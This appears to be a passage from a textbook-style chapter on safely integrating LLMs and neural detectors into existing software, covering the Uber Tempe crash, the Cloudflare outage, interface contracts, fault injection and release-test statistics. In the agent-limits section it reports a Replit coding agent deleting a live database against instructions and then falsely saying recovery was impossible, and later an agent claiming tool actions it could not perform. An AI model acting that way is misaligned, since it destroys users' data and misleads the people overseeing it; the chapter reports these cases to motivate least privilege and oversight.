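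Engineers can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same pedestrians and counting the joint misses. In 10,000 encounters, independent detectors would produce about 1, and detectors that share a tenth of their misses would produce about 11. The count covers only causes of joint misses that occur in the test set. If the test set has no images with low sun, the detectors may look independent in testing but miss the same pedestrians when the sun is low.

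### How Uber's test car lost its original braking in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which was still in development, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the system's own data.

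| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
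| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had therefore found her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. The wrong labels might not have been fatal if Uber had designed the software to keep her earlier positions when the label changed.

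The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to step in during that second, but the software gave the operator no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake at up to 7 m/s² if that could prevent the collision. In this case it could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned only to slow down gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

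Uber had also capped how quickly braking could build up, at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so even without the delay it would have slowed by only about 8 mph before impact. With the cap of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it could have slowed by about 16 mph. The caps made braking gentler in a false alarm but less effective in a real emergency, and the carmaker's 3.5 m/s² limit involves the same tradeoff.

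The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, an arrangement that Volvo had made possible. The companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the pedestrian function could work, so the true figure may well be lower than 17. Even so, the alternative on the night was no emergency braking.

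When Uber added its new system, it took away a protection that the unmodified car had. The NTSB found that this removed "a layer of safety redundancy" without replacing its full capabilities. After the crash, Uber's engineers moved their radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Both obstacles were ordinary integration problems. Uber also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

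The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Before the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no staff with a background in safety management. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Uber therefore relied on one person's attention while also disabling the factory automatic braking. A safety team that reviewed both decisions together would have had reason to stop one of them.

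The carmaker could repeat the mistake without switching anything off. If a programmer makes the braking code wait for the camera to confirm each radar detection, the car will no longer brake for objects that the radar detects but the camera misses. Before adding the network, the engineers should list every protection the car already has and write a requirement for each. One requirement might be that the car still brakes for everything it braked for before, even when the camera is running but detects nothing.

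Integration remains a weakness in the auto industry. The NTSB investigated Ford's partial automation and reported in March 2026 that Ford's implementation had deficiencies and that federal guidelines for integrating driver-assistance systems were lacking (NTSB, 2026).

### Limits for LLMs that can act

Many organisations build *agents*, LLMs that can run commands or call other programs. Suppose the hospital wants an agent that reads the letter, sets the code and books the appointment. A wrong output could now change or delete records, so limits on the agent's access matter more than its accuracy on test letters.

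In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

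Lemkin told the agent in a conversation not to make changes, but nothing enforced the ban because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Under *least privilege*, a component gets only the access its task requires. The hospital's agent would have its own database account, which could read the current letter and write to two fields but could not delete anything or open other patients' records. The database would enforce these limits whatever text the LLM produced, including text produced in response to instructions hidden in a letter.

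An *allow-list* narrows this further by naming the permitted actions and rejecting all others. The agent might be allowed only to set a code from 1 to 4 and to book a free slot in the right clinic. A list of forbidden actions is much weaker, because its author has to think of every harmful command in advance. Neither kind of list stops the agent from making a wrong choice among permitted actions, such as giving an urgent patient a code of 4.

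The hospital can make many of those mistakes reversible. The software can keep each old value, log who or what changed it, and hold new bookings for a day before sending them to patients. Reversal worked for Lemkin, though it might not have if the agent had also been able to delete the backups. The hospital should check that data can be recovered by actually restoring it, since the agent's statement about recovery was false. Reversal also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The hospital can correct a wrong code in seconds, but that doesn't undo a three-month wait for a patient who was losing their sight.

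The hospital can require a person's approval for actions that it can't undo. This is the usual safeguard for agents, but the Tempe crash shows how human oversight can fail. Uber's operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the system in control. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. NTSB called this a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Uber had reason to expect such lapses, because infrequent video checks had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Supervising a car differs from approving a booking, but both require a person to stay alert for a rare mistake.

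A booking clerk who has to approve 2,000 actions a week will soon approve them by reflex. The hospital should therefore require approval only for a few consequential actions, such as cancelling an appointment or discharging a referral. The clerk should see the original letter beside the proposed action, because the LLM's summary may leave out the same symptom the LLM missed. The team can also add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and count how many the clerk approves, with software that blocks them from being carried out.

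## Testing the interface between the model and the existing code

Checkers, allow-lists and fallbacks depend on ordinary code that sends data to the learned component and reads its replies. If that code misreads a reply, the hospital can give an urgent patient a routine appointment even though the LLM chose the right urgency code. Feature teams already have most of the skills needed to test this software. They can specify exactly what the records system should do with each possible reply, even though nobody can predict which reply the LLM will give to a particular letter.

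### Outages in one of Google's pipelines

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. It classifies the outages by whether machine learning caused them and by whether spreading the work over many computers caused them. Most did not come from the machine learning. According to *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022), 60 of the 96 outages were not directly related to machine learning. These were typically caused by scheduler errors or by incorrectly joining data from several sources.

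*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by a Google engineer, attributes 30 percent of outages to causes "inherent to ML" and 40 percent to causes inherent to distributed systems. Huyen's numbers leave 36 outages, or 38 percent, for machine learning, so the two accounts probably classify outages slightly differently.

Such a list includes only the outages that somebody noticed. People may not notice when a model becomes slightly worse, as they would if a pipeline stopped, so machine learning's share of all failures could be higher than its share of outages. The figures are also old and come from one company, and Huyen expected the share of ordinary software failures to fall as tools matured. Even so, the figures are a good reason to check the surrounding code early when a learned component seems to malfunction.

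### How a model's output spreads through other software

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had described the underlying problem five years earlier in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that a learned component weakens the boundaries that normally let programmers change one part of a system without disturbing the others. As an illustration rather than a measurement, they suggested that a mature system might contain at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages.

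"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" sums up the entanglement of a model's inputs as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies the phrase to settings and data selection too. Replacing a model can also disrupt anything that was adjusted to compensate for the old model's mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to find urgent letters, and a clinic manager notices that it finds too few. The manager adds 20 percent to its count in a staffing spreadsheet. When the records team installs a better LLM, the spreadsheet overestimates the number of urgent letters.

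The records team may never have heard of that spreadsheet. Sculley and colleagues call such a program an *undeclared consumer*, meaning one that uses a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. Engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is convenient, so undeclared consumers accumulate unless something such as access restrictions prevents it.

A *feedback loop* arises when a model's output influences the data later used to train or evaluate the model. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* gives the example of a program that scores 100 videos and shows only the top ten. The other 90 get no clicks, so the next training set contains no evidence that anyone would have liked them. The carmaker would create a similar loop if its cars saved images only when the network detected a pedestrian, because the pedestrians it missed would never reach the training set.

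The hospital doesn't train its LLM, but it could still create a feedback loop in its testing. If the triage nurse builds next year's test set from the urgency codes stored in the records system, many of the "correct" answers will be the LLM's own. The LLM would then score well on the letters it had miscoded. People outside the hospital can also create a loop, for example if family doctors notice that certain phrases get patients early appointments and start using them more.

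### Defects in software built on LLMs

In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such problems in 100 open-source applications. Each application combined an LLM with a database that the software searches for relevant passages. The researchers counted a problem only if developers could reduce it by changing how the parts interact, without altering the LLM. They found 546 defects and grouped them into 18 patterns. Of the 100 applications, 77 had more than three kinds of defect.

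The researchers started from more than 3,000 issue reports. For closed reports, they checked the project's history to see whether developers had confirmed and fixed the bug. For open reports, they wrote inputs to reproduce the bug. This gave 320 confirmed defects. They found the other 226 by searching all 100 applications for each defect pattern, so those depend more on their judgement.

Several patterns could affect the hospital directly:

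| Pattern | Applications affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No check on the format of the input | 83 of 100 | A program treated a scanned PDF as an empty file |
| Input longer than the LLM's limit | 85 of 100 | A program sent whole documents, which were cut short |
| Reply in a format the next program can't use | 26 of 100 | A finance module expected one data format and sometimes got another |
| Weak error handling | 10 of 100 | A program showed a vague error message and made no attempt at repair |

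The 83 applications lacked a check, but that doesn't show how often bad input reached them. Length limits have grown since 2024, so input that exceeds them is probably less common now. The scanned PDF is still a realistic danger, because the hospital receives scanned letters and an LLM given an empty page might return a code anyway.

Timing caused failures too. One application was built on the assumption that the LLM would produce replies faster than the code processed them. Each part worked properly on its own, but in the researchers' test the LLM took 0.82 seconds per file and the code took 0.66, so the code tried to read from an empty queue and crashed.

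*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,268 posts and pieces of code containing bugs in agents. Crashes were the most common effect, at 61 percent on the question site Stack Overflow and 47 percent on the code-hosting site GitHub. Silent failures made up only 2 and 6 percent, respectively.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a very different figure in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They read 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four agent projects and kept the 255 that depended on both a particular LLM reply and how the surrounding code handled it. Of these, 108 (42 percent) were silent failures and 71 were crashes. In one silent failure, a coding agent reported that it had run a program and inspected its network traffic, although it had no access to the tools to do so.

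The difference arises partly because Islam and colleagues put incorrect output in a separate category, about 15 to 17 percent of their cases, which Chen and colleagues would often count as silent. The samples also differ. People tend to ask for help when a program stops with an error message, whereas Chen and colleagues selected bugs at the boundary with the model. The sample from Chen and colleagues is the closer match for the hospital, but its 42 percent may still be too low because it includes only silent errors that somebody noticed.

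Chen and colleagues also compared what happened when an LLM called a tool with an argument that the surrounding code couldn't handle. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash. In Google's Gemini-CLI, the agent kept retrying in a loop in 13 of 29 cases. In CrewAI, another toolkit, the user got a raw error message in 5 of 7. The effect of a bad argument therefore depends heavily on the receiving code, which developers can change without waiting for a better LLM.

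The interface can fail even when the model's reply is valid. Gemini's model once wrote a description containing backticks for a code change. The surrounding code passed the description to a command line, which treated the text between the backticks as a command and dropped it from the description.

### What open-source projects leave out

We can learn little from these samples about software like the hospital's. Shao and colleagues studied applications that developers had built around an LLM. Half had fewer than about 6,500 lines of code, and around 40 percent were less than a year old. An old records system may have hundreds of times as much code, much of it written by programmers who have left, and it may send data to other programs that nobody has listed.

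Public bug reports also miss failures that cross departments. If the LLM's output breaks a waiting-time report, the finance office may correct the number by hand each month and never tell the records team. Interviews can reveal some of these failures. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), based on interviews with engineers at companies, describes undocumented "tribal knowledge" about pipelines that builds up when engineers fix bugs quickly without recording the changes. The engineers relied on rollbacks and elaborate rules to block incorrect outputs.

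Enterprise systems could have fewer interface defects than open-source ones because companies often test more strictly, or they could have more because their systems have more hidden connections. None of these studies can show which is true, so a company has to examine its own system.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries web traffic for a large number of sites. Its Bot Management system uses a learned model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a program and not a person. The model reads a *feature file*, a list of the traits it uses, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network. In its own account of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) describes how a change to a database led to a failure in the software that reads this file:

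1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could see details of some tables they could already reach indirectly.
2. The program that built the feature file asked for the columns of one table without naming the database it wanted. After the change, the answer also included duplicate columns from a second database.
3. The program wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, and the file now contained more than 200.
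4. An automatic process sent the file to machines across the network.
5. The bot module on those machines accepted at most 200 features, because it reserved memory for them in advance. In Cloudflare's new proxy, the software that handles incoming requests, the code detected that the file was too large but had no way to handle the error. It crashed, and visitors got error pages.
6. Cloudflare's old proxy, which still served some customers, kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

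(Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 is more than a tripling, which its account doesn't explain.)

The old proxy failed silently. Customers who had set rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores would have noticed nothing. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (ThousandEyes, 2025) reports that the internet monitoring company's outside checks detected the server errors within minutes. Such checks can't detect a wrong score when the page still loads.

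Engineers took some time to find the cause. Only part of the database cluster had the new permissions at first, so each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. At 13:05 they moved two internal services to the old proxy, which reduced the damage. At 14:30, about three hours after customers saw the first errors, they distributed a correct file, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

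The limit of 200 worked as a check on the file, but the new proxy had no safe action to take when the file failed that check. Testing the bot model's accuracy would not have prevented the failure, because the model did not cause it.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, before it had finished its repairs. The outage affected 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. A change to a security tool triggered it, but the programmers had again assumed that an input would always be valid. Repairing the feature file alone would not have prevented this outage.

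On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reported that it had completed the work that would have avoided both outages. It now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. A service that receives an unreadable file keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, the service either continues with reduced function or stops, whichever the team has judged less harmful. Engineering rules require services to check the state of whatever they depend on before processing, and AI reviewers flag code that departs from the rules. Cloudflare predicts that a similar file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected the problem. This is the company's own prediction, but the changes address the steps that failed.

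### Finding every consumer of the urgency code

The hospital's records system has a weakness like the old proxy's. A rule written years ago makes its booking program treat any unknown urgency code as code 4, which means routine. Booking staff could choose only codes 1 to 4 on their screen, so the rule affected only a few blank records copied from an earlier system. The LLM's replies don't pass through that screen, so if one contains an unknown code, the program will treat the case as routine.

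Dormant code can do a lot of damage when something new triggers it. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

The records team first has to find every program that reads the urgency code. Developers can search the source code for the field's name, but this misses spreadsheets and reports that connect directly to the database. They should also log which accounts read the field, for long enough to include monthly and quarterly reports. Then they can restrict access to the programs they have found. It's safer to try this on a copy of the system first, because cutting off an unknown program in a working hospital could itself cause harm.

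Suppose they find four consumers:

| Consumer | Use of codes 1 to 4 | Response to any other value |
|---|---|---|
| Booking program | Sets how soon the patient is seen | Treats the letter as routine |
| Nurse's daily list | Shows letters coded 2 to 4 for a second look | Leaves the letter out |
| Waiting-time report | Counts patients by urgency | Counts the patient as routine |
| Eye clinic's staffing spreadsheet | Estimates demand for early appointments | Ignores the letter |

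The first two rows are dangerous together. If the LLM replies "nurse" to an incomplete letter, as the consultant requires, and a developer stores that word in the urgency field, the booking program makes a routine appointment and the nurse's list omits the letter. The LLM's reply is correct, but the old code causes a long wait for a letter that should have gone to a nurse.

The LLM may send up to 100 ordinary letters a week to the nurse. If urgent cases are as common among these as among all letters, 3 urgent patients a week would be sent to the nurse, or about 156 a year. The consultant had set a limit of 12 missed urgent letters.

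### Writing the contract

An *interface contract* states what one program may send to another and what the receiver must do with it. For a learned component, it should cover at least the format, range and timing of the data, and what happens when data is missing.

| | Hospital's urgency code | Car's pedestrian detections |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A code or the word "nurse", followed by a sentence from the letter | Positions in metres from the front of the car |
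| Range | Codes 1 to 4 only | Distances from 0 to 150 metres |
| Timing | A reply within 60 seconds, carrying the letter's reference number | No more than 0.2 seconds since the camera took the image |
| Absence | After a second failed attempt, the letter goes to the nurse's queue | An empty list means no pedestrian detected, and no message means the camera is unavailable |

The braking code must not measure a detection's age from when the message arrives, because a message that spent half a second in a queue would then look new. At 60 km/h, the car travels more than 8 metres in that time. The hospital needs the reference number because, without it, a late reply could attach one patient's code to another patient's letter.

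Empty results are easy to misinterpret because old code often represents "nothing found" and "no answer" in the same way. The braking code might hold an empty list of pedestrians in both cases. If the camera fails, the car then behaves as if the camera were working and had detected no pedestrians.

The contract also applies to what the old code sends. Before calling the LLM, the hospital's software should confirm that it extracted text from every page, so that a scan doesn't arrive as an empty letter. It should also confirm that the whole letter fits within the LLM's limit, since the most worrying symptom may be in the last paragraph.

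When a reply nearly matches the required format, it is safer to reject it, ask the LLM once more, and send the letter to the nurse if the second reply also fails. If 1 percent of replies fail both times, that adds 20 letters a week, or about 40 minutes of the nurse's time. Developers will be tempted to accept near matches instead. Chen and colleagues describe a change to LangChain that let its code accept "Not relevant (NO)" where it had required a plain yes or no. This can be sensible for a search tool, but at the hospital, a program that took the first digit it found would read "4 weeks of symptoms, code 1" as code 4.

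A single digit also carries no record of where it came from. Sculley and colleagues recommend that a prediction carry information about the model that produced it and how to use it. The hospital can leave the old field as it is and add new ones for the LLM version, the prompt version and whether a person confirmed the code. Software that reads the old field is unaffected, and the triage nurse can use the new fields to keep the LLM's unconfirmed codes out of the test set.

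### Injecting bad values

*Fault injection* means deliberately introducing errors to see how a system responds. The hospital's testers replace the LLM with a *stub*, a small program that returns whatever reply they choose. They connect it to a copy of the records system and follow each letter through to the appointment, rather than checking only the urgency field, because the harm occurs in the programs that read that field.

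| What the stub returns | Result if the developer stores the reply unchecked | Result the contract requires |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | Routine appointment, and the letter is missing from the nurse's list | Nurse's queue |
| An empty reply | The same | Second attempt, then nurse's queue |
| "Urgent" instead of 1 | The same | Second attempt, then nurse's queue |
| A valid code with another letter's reference number | The wrong patient may get the code | Rejection and an alert to the developer |
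| A valid code after ten minutes | It may overwrite the nurse's decision | Rejection |
| A 4 for an urgent letter | Routine appointment | Routine appointment |

The contract cannot catch the mistake in the last row, so the hospital still needs its checker, the nurse's second look and a test of how often the LLM makes that mistake.

Each of the six tests has one correct result, and the stub returns the same reply every time. The team can therefore add the tests to the regression suite and require them all to pass, as it does for any other feature. Chen and colleagues recommend preserving the LLM reply that triggered a bug, so that developers can test a repair without waiting for the LLM to make the same mistake again. Whenever the LLM gives a strange reply in service, the records team should remove the patient's details and save the reply as a new test.

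A stub returns only the responses the testers thought of, so the team also needs a few tests with the real LLM. These should check that the output meets the contract, not that it matches exact wording. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (Murphy and Underwood, 2025) gives the example of a test that prompts the model for the number of legs humans have and expects "Two". A newer model might answer that most people have two but some have one or none, and the test would fail a good answer.

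The team should also inject faults into its own files. Cloudflare's bad file came from inside the company, and one of the first fixes it planned was to check such files as strictly as user input. At the hospital, testers could supply an empty prompt, a triage guideline with every section repeated, or a list of clinics with one missing.

The carmaker can test the braking code on a bench by sending it thousands of detections at once, distances in the wrong unit, or nothing at all. Engineers can also send the same image repeatedly with a new timestamp on each copy. This simulates a frozen camera whose messages still satisfy the timing rule, so the engineers need a separate check that the image is changing.

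### Last good value, fail open or fail closed

When a check fails, the receiving program can use the last good value, *fail open* by carrying on without the component, or *fail closed* by holding back the action that depends on it. Cloudflare tries the last good value first, which suits its feature file because a list of traits from ten minutes ago is nearly as useful as a new one.

Reusing the last good value doesn't suit an urgency code, because the last good code belongs to a different patient. Failing open would mean booking the patient without a code, which is what the old default does. The hospital should therefore fail closed and book no appointment until the nurse has read the letter. This is safe only while the nurse can keep up, because a letter waiting in a queue can also delay an urgent patient. The hospital can, however, reuse the last good version of its prompt, unless the triage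 guideline has changed since that version was written.

In the car, the last good detection is useful for a fraction of a second, since a pedestrian can't move far in that time. After that, the braking code should fail open by returning to radar-only braking and warning the driver. Failing closed might mean stopping the car whenever the camera produces no output, which would be dangerous on a busy road.

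The old booking rule still needs to be fixed. Even a one-line change that sends unknown codes to the nurse could also send years of blank records to the nurse's queue. The developers can first make the database refuse any new urgency code other than 1, 2, 3 or 4. They also have to write code to handle a refusal, or the software will crash after detecting a bad value, as Cloudflare's did. Once they have dealt with the blank records, they can change the rule.

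## Testing the component before release

A stub test has one right result, but the records team already knows that the real LLM will miss some urgent letters. A test on a few hundred letters can only estimate how often it misses them. Before the test, the team has to decide how many letters it needs and how many misses it will accept.

### How many urgent letters the hospital needs

Suppose the LLM misses a share *p* of urgent letters. It then handles one urgent letter correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* letters in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run is good evidence against a high miss rate only if a model with that miss rate would rarely produce one. Testers usually take "rarely" to mean at most 5 percent of the time, which gives:

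(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, so 299 urgent letters without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers often approximate this bound with the rule of three, which puts the failure rate below about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without a failure.

The LLM can miss once and still pass, but the test must then be longer. The team adds the probability of exactly one miss, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none, and finds the smallest *n* for which the sum is at most 0.05. For a 1 percent limit, that is 473 letters. The table also covers the stricter limit of 0.8 percent, which applies if the nurse's second look catches only half of the LLM's misses.

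| Misses in the test | Urgent letters needed to support a rate below 1% | Weeks to collect them at 60 a week | Urgent letters needed to support a rate below 0.8% | Weeks to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5 | 373 | 7 |
| 1 | 473 | 8 | 592 | 10 |
| 2 | 628 | 11 | 785 | 14 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a confidence figure like this 95 percent describes how hard the test is to pass. If the LLM missed 1 percent or more of urgent letters, it would get through such a test without a miss at most 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent is not the probability that this LLM is good enough, which also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

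A short test often rejects a good model. An LLM that misses 0.5 percent of urgent letters meets the 1 percent limit, but has only a 22 percent chance of handling 299 letters without a miss. Even an LLM that misses 0.1 percent would fail about one such test in four. If the team collects 628 letters and allows two misses, the second LLM's chance of passing rises from 74 to 97 percent. The extra six weeks are probably justified, because a team that rejects a good model will be tempted to repeat the test until it passes.

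The team should also choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans for 299 letters, sees one miss, and extends the test to 473. An LLM that misses exactly 1 percent then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing is 7.6 percent instead of 5.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats each letter as an independent trial. But one family practice may use the same template for all its referrals, and the LLM may misread that template every time. Suppose the 299 letters come in groups of five, each from a single practice, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. Statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, so the letters carry about as much information as 166 independent ones. A clean result then supports a miss rate below 1.8 percent rather than 1 percent.

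Clustering is a bigger problem for the camera. A pedestrian in view for three seconds appears in 90 frames at 30 frames a second, but those frames are closer to one trial than to 90. The carmaker should count encounters with different people, preferably on different streets and days.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) model a classifier whose results may each depend on the previous one. As the failure-free run gets longer, the confidence that a cautious assessor can justify rises and then falls. A very long failure-free run may mean that the classifier is good, or that it has been working only in easy conditions. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that an assessor needs more testing to regain confidence after consecutive failures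 than after the same number spread out.

The test letters must also resemble the letters that the LLM will handle in service. If the team finds urgent letters by searching the archive for those that staff marked urgent, the test will omit vaguely worded ones that staff wrongly marked routine, which the LLM is probably most likely to miss. To find all of those, clinicians would have to read every letter that arrives, about 10,000 to obtain 299 urgent ones. It would take less reading to include all the letters that staff recognised as urgent and have clinicians reread a random sample of the rest.

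The LLM and its developers must not have seen the test letters before. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 299 letters and keeps one that makes no mistakes. If each prompt missed 1 percent of urgent letters and their results were independent, the chance that at least one prompt would make no mistakes is 64 percent. Testing every prompt on the same letters means the results are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent. The team needs one set of letters for improving the prompt and another reserved for the release test. Once developers have used a failed release test to revise the prompt, those letters belong in the first set.

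Wrong reference codes matter more as the limit gets stricter. At a limit of 1 percent, a single mislabelled letter among 299 can decide whether the LLM passes. Clinicians should review every apparent miss without seeing which code came from the LLM. They should review some apparent successes too, or their corrections will all favour the LLM.

### Results by subgroup

The LLM can pass the test overall and still do poorly on one group of letters. Of the 299 urgent letters, perhaps 30 concern eyes and 12 arrived as scans. Finding no misses among 30 letters supports a miss rate below 9.5 percent, but with only 12 letters the bound rises to 22 percent. Even if the LLM missed one in ten urgent scanned letters, there would be a 28 percent chance that the test found no misses among the 12 scans.

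The hospital would need 2,990 urgent letters, almost a year's supply, to demonstrate a miss rate below 1 percent in each of ten clinics. It can't do that for every group, so the consultant has to choose the groups where a miss is most harmful or most likely and collect extra letters there. Eye clinic letters and scans would be sensible choices. When the team calculates the overall rate, it should weight each group's results by how common the group is, because the extra letters leave those groups overrepresented in the sample.

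The carmaker has to test the network against the separate target for each condition, and should also look for groups without their own target on which it performs poorly. If the network misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 12 of the 20 are among the 300 people wearing dark coats at night, the miss rate is 0.2 percent overall but 4 percent for that group.

Misses and false alarms also need separate counts. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only the total. If there are no failures, the two assessors reach the same conclusion. After one failure, the assessor who knows only the total can claim to have restored confidence with far less further testing, in one case about a thousandth of what the detailed analysis requires. Leaving out the kind of failure therefore makes the calculation too optimistic, even though its users believe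 it is cautious.

### Why testing alone can't show 10⁻⁸ failures per hour

The same reasoning gives a very different answer for a whole vehicle. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3 ÷ λ. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore takes about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and any significant change to the software during that time would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours were still valid evidence.

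That figure comes from ISO 26262, which sets it for hardware, not software. According to a technical note by the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020), the hardware part of the standard allows at most 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. These limits cover random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips or a connection that breaks, but not systematic failures, which come from the design. If every copy of the network misses the same pedestrian, that is a systematic failure, so the carmaker has no reason to treat 10⁻⁸ as the standard's target for the network.

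Software engineers knew this argument long before neural networks were common. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait over a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

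*Reliability growth models* predict reliability by extrapolating from the failures found and fixed so far. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers fixed the first bug, and on 0.08 percent after they fixed the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

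*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with each result. If the tester starts with no useful knowledge and sees no failures in *t*₀ hours, the chance that the software will survive another *t* hours is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the software therefore has a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and the tester can be 95 percent sure of only about the next 53.

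They then looked for other evidence that might close the gap:

- **A good development record.** If a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, the expected chance of success in the next is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 92 percent, which is a long way from near certainty.
- **Several independently written versions.** These do improve reliability, but versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the gain is much smaller than independence would imply.
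- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these sources helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the improvement to fall well short of what the most critical systems need.

Service experience has the same limit. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. It was the only recorded failure of this kind in more than 8.7 million flights with that software. At 95 percent confidence, one failure in 8.7 million flights supports a rate below about one in 1.8 million, which is excellent but still far from one in a billion.

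The ceiling hardly affects the hospital, because its limit on misses is about 1 percent rather than one in a billion. The carmaker can also test most of what it needs. To show that the component misses fewer than 1 percent of pedestrians, it needs 299 independent encounters without a miss. The rest of the vehicle's safety has to come from the radar, the braking logic and evidence about how often they fail together. The evidence about joint failures is the weakest part of the argument, because these failures are rare and it takes many test encounters to reveal them.

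### How prior evidence and simulation help

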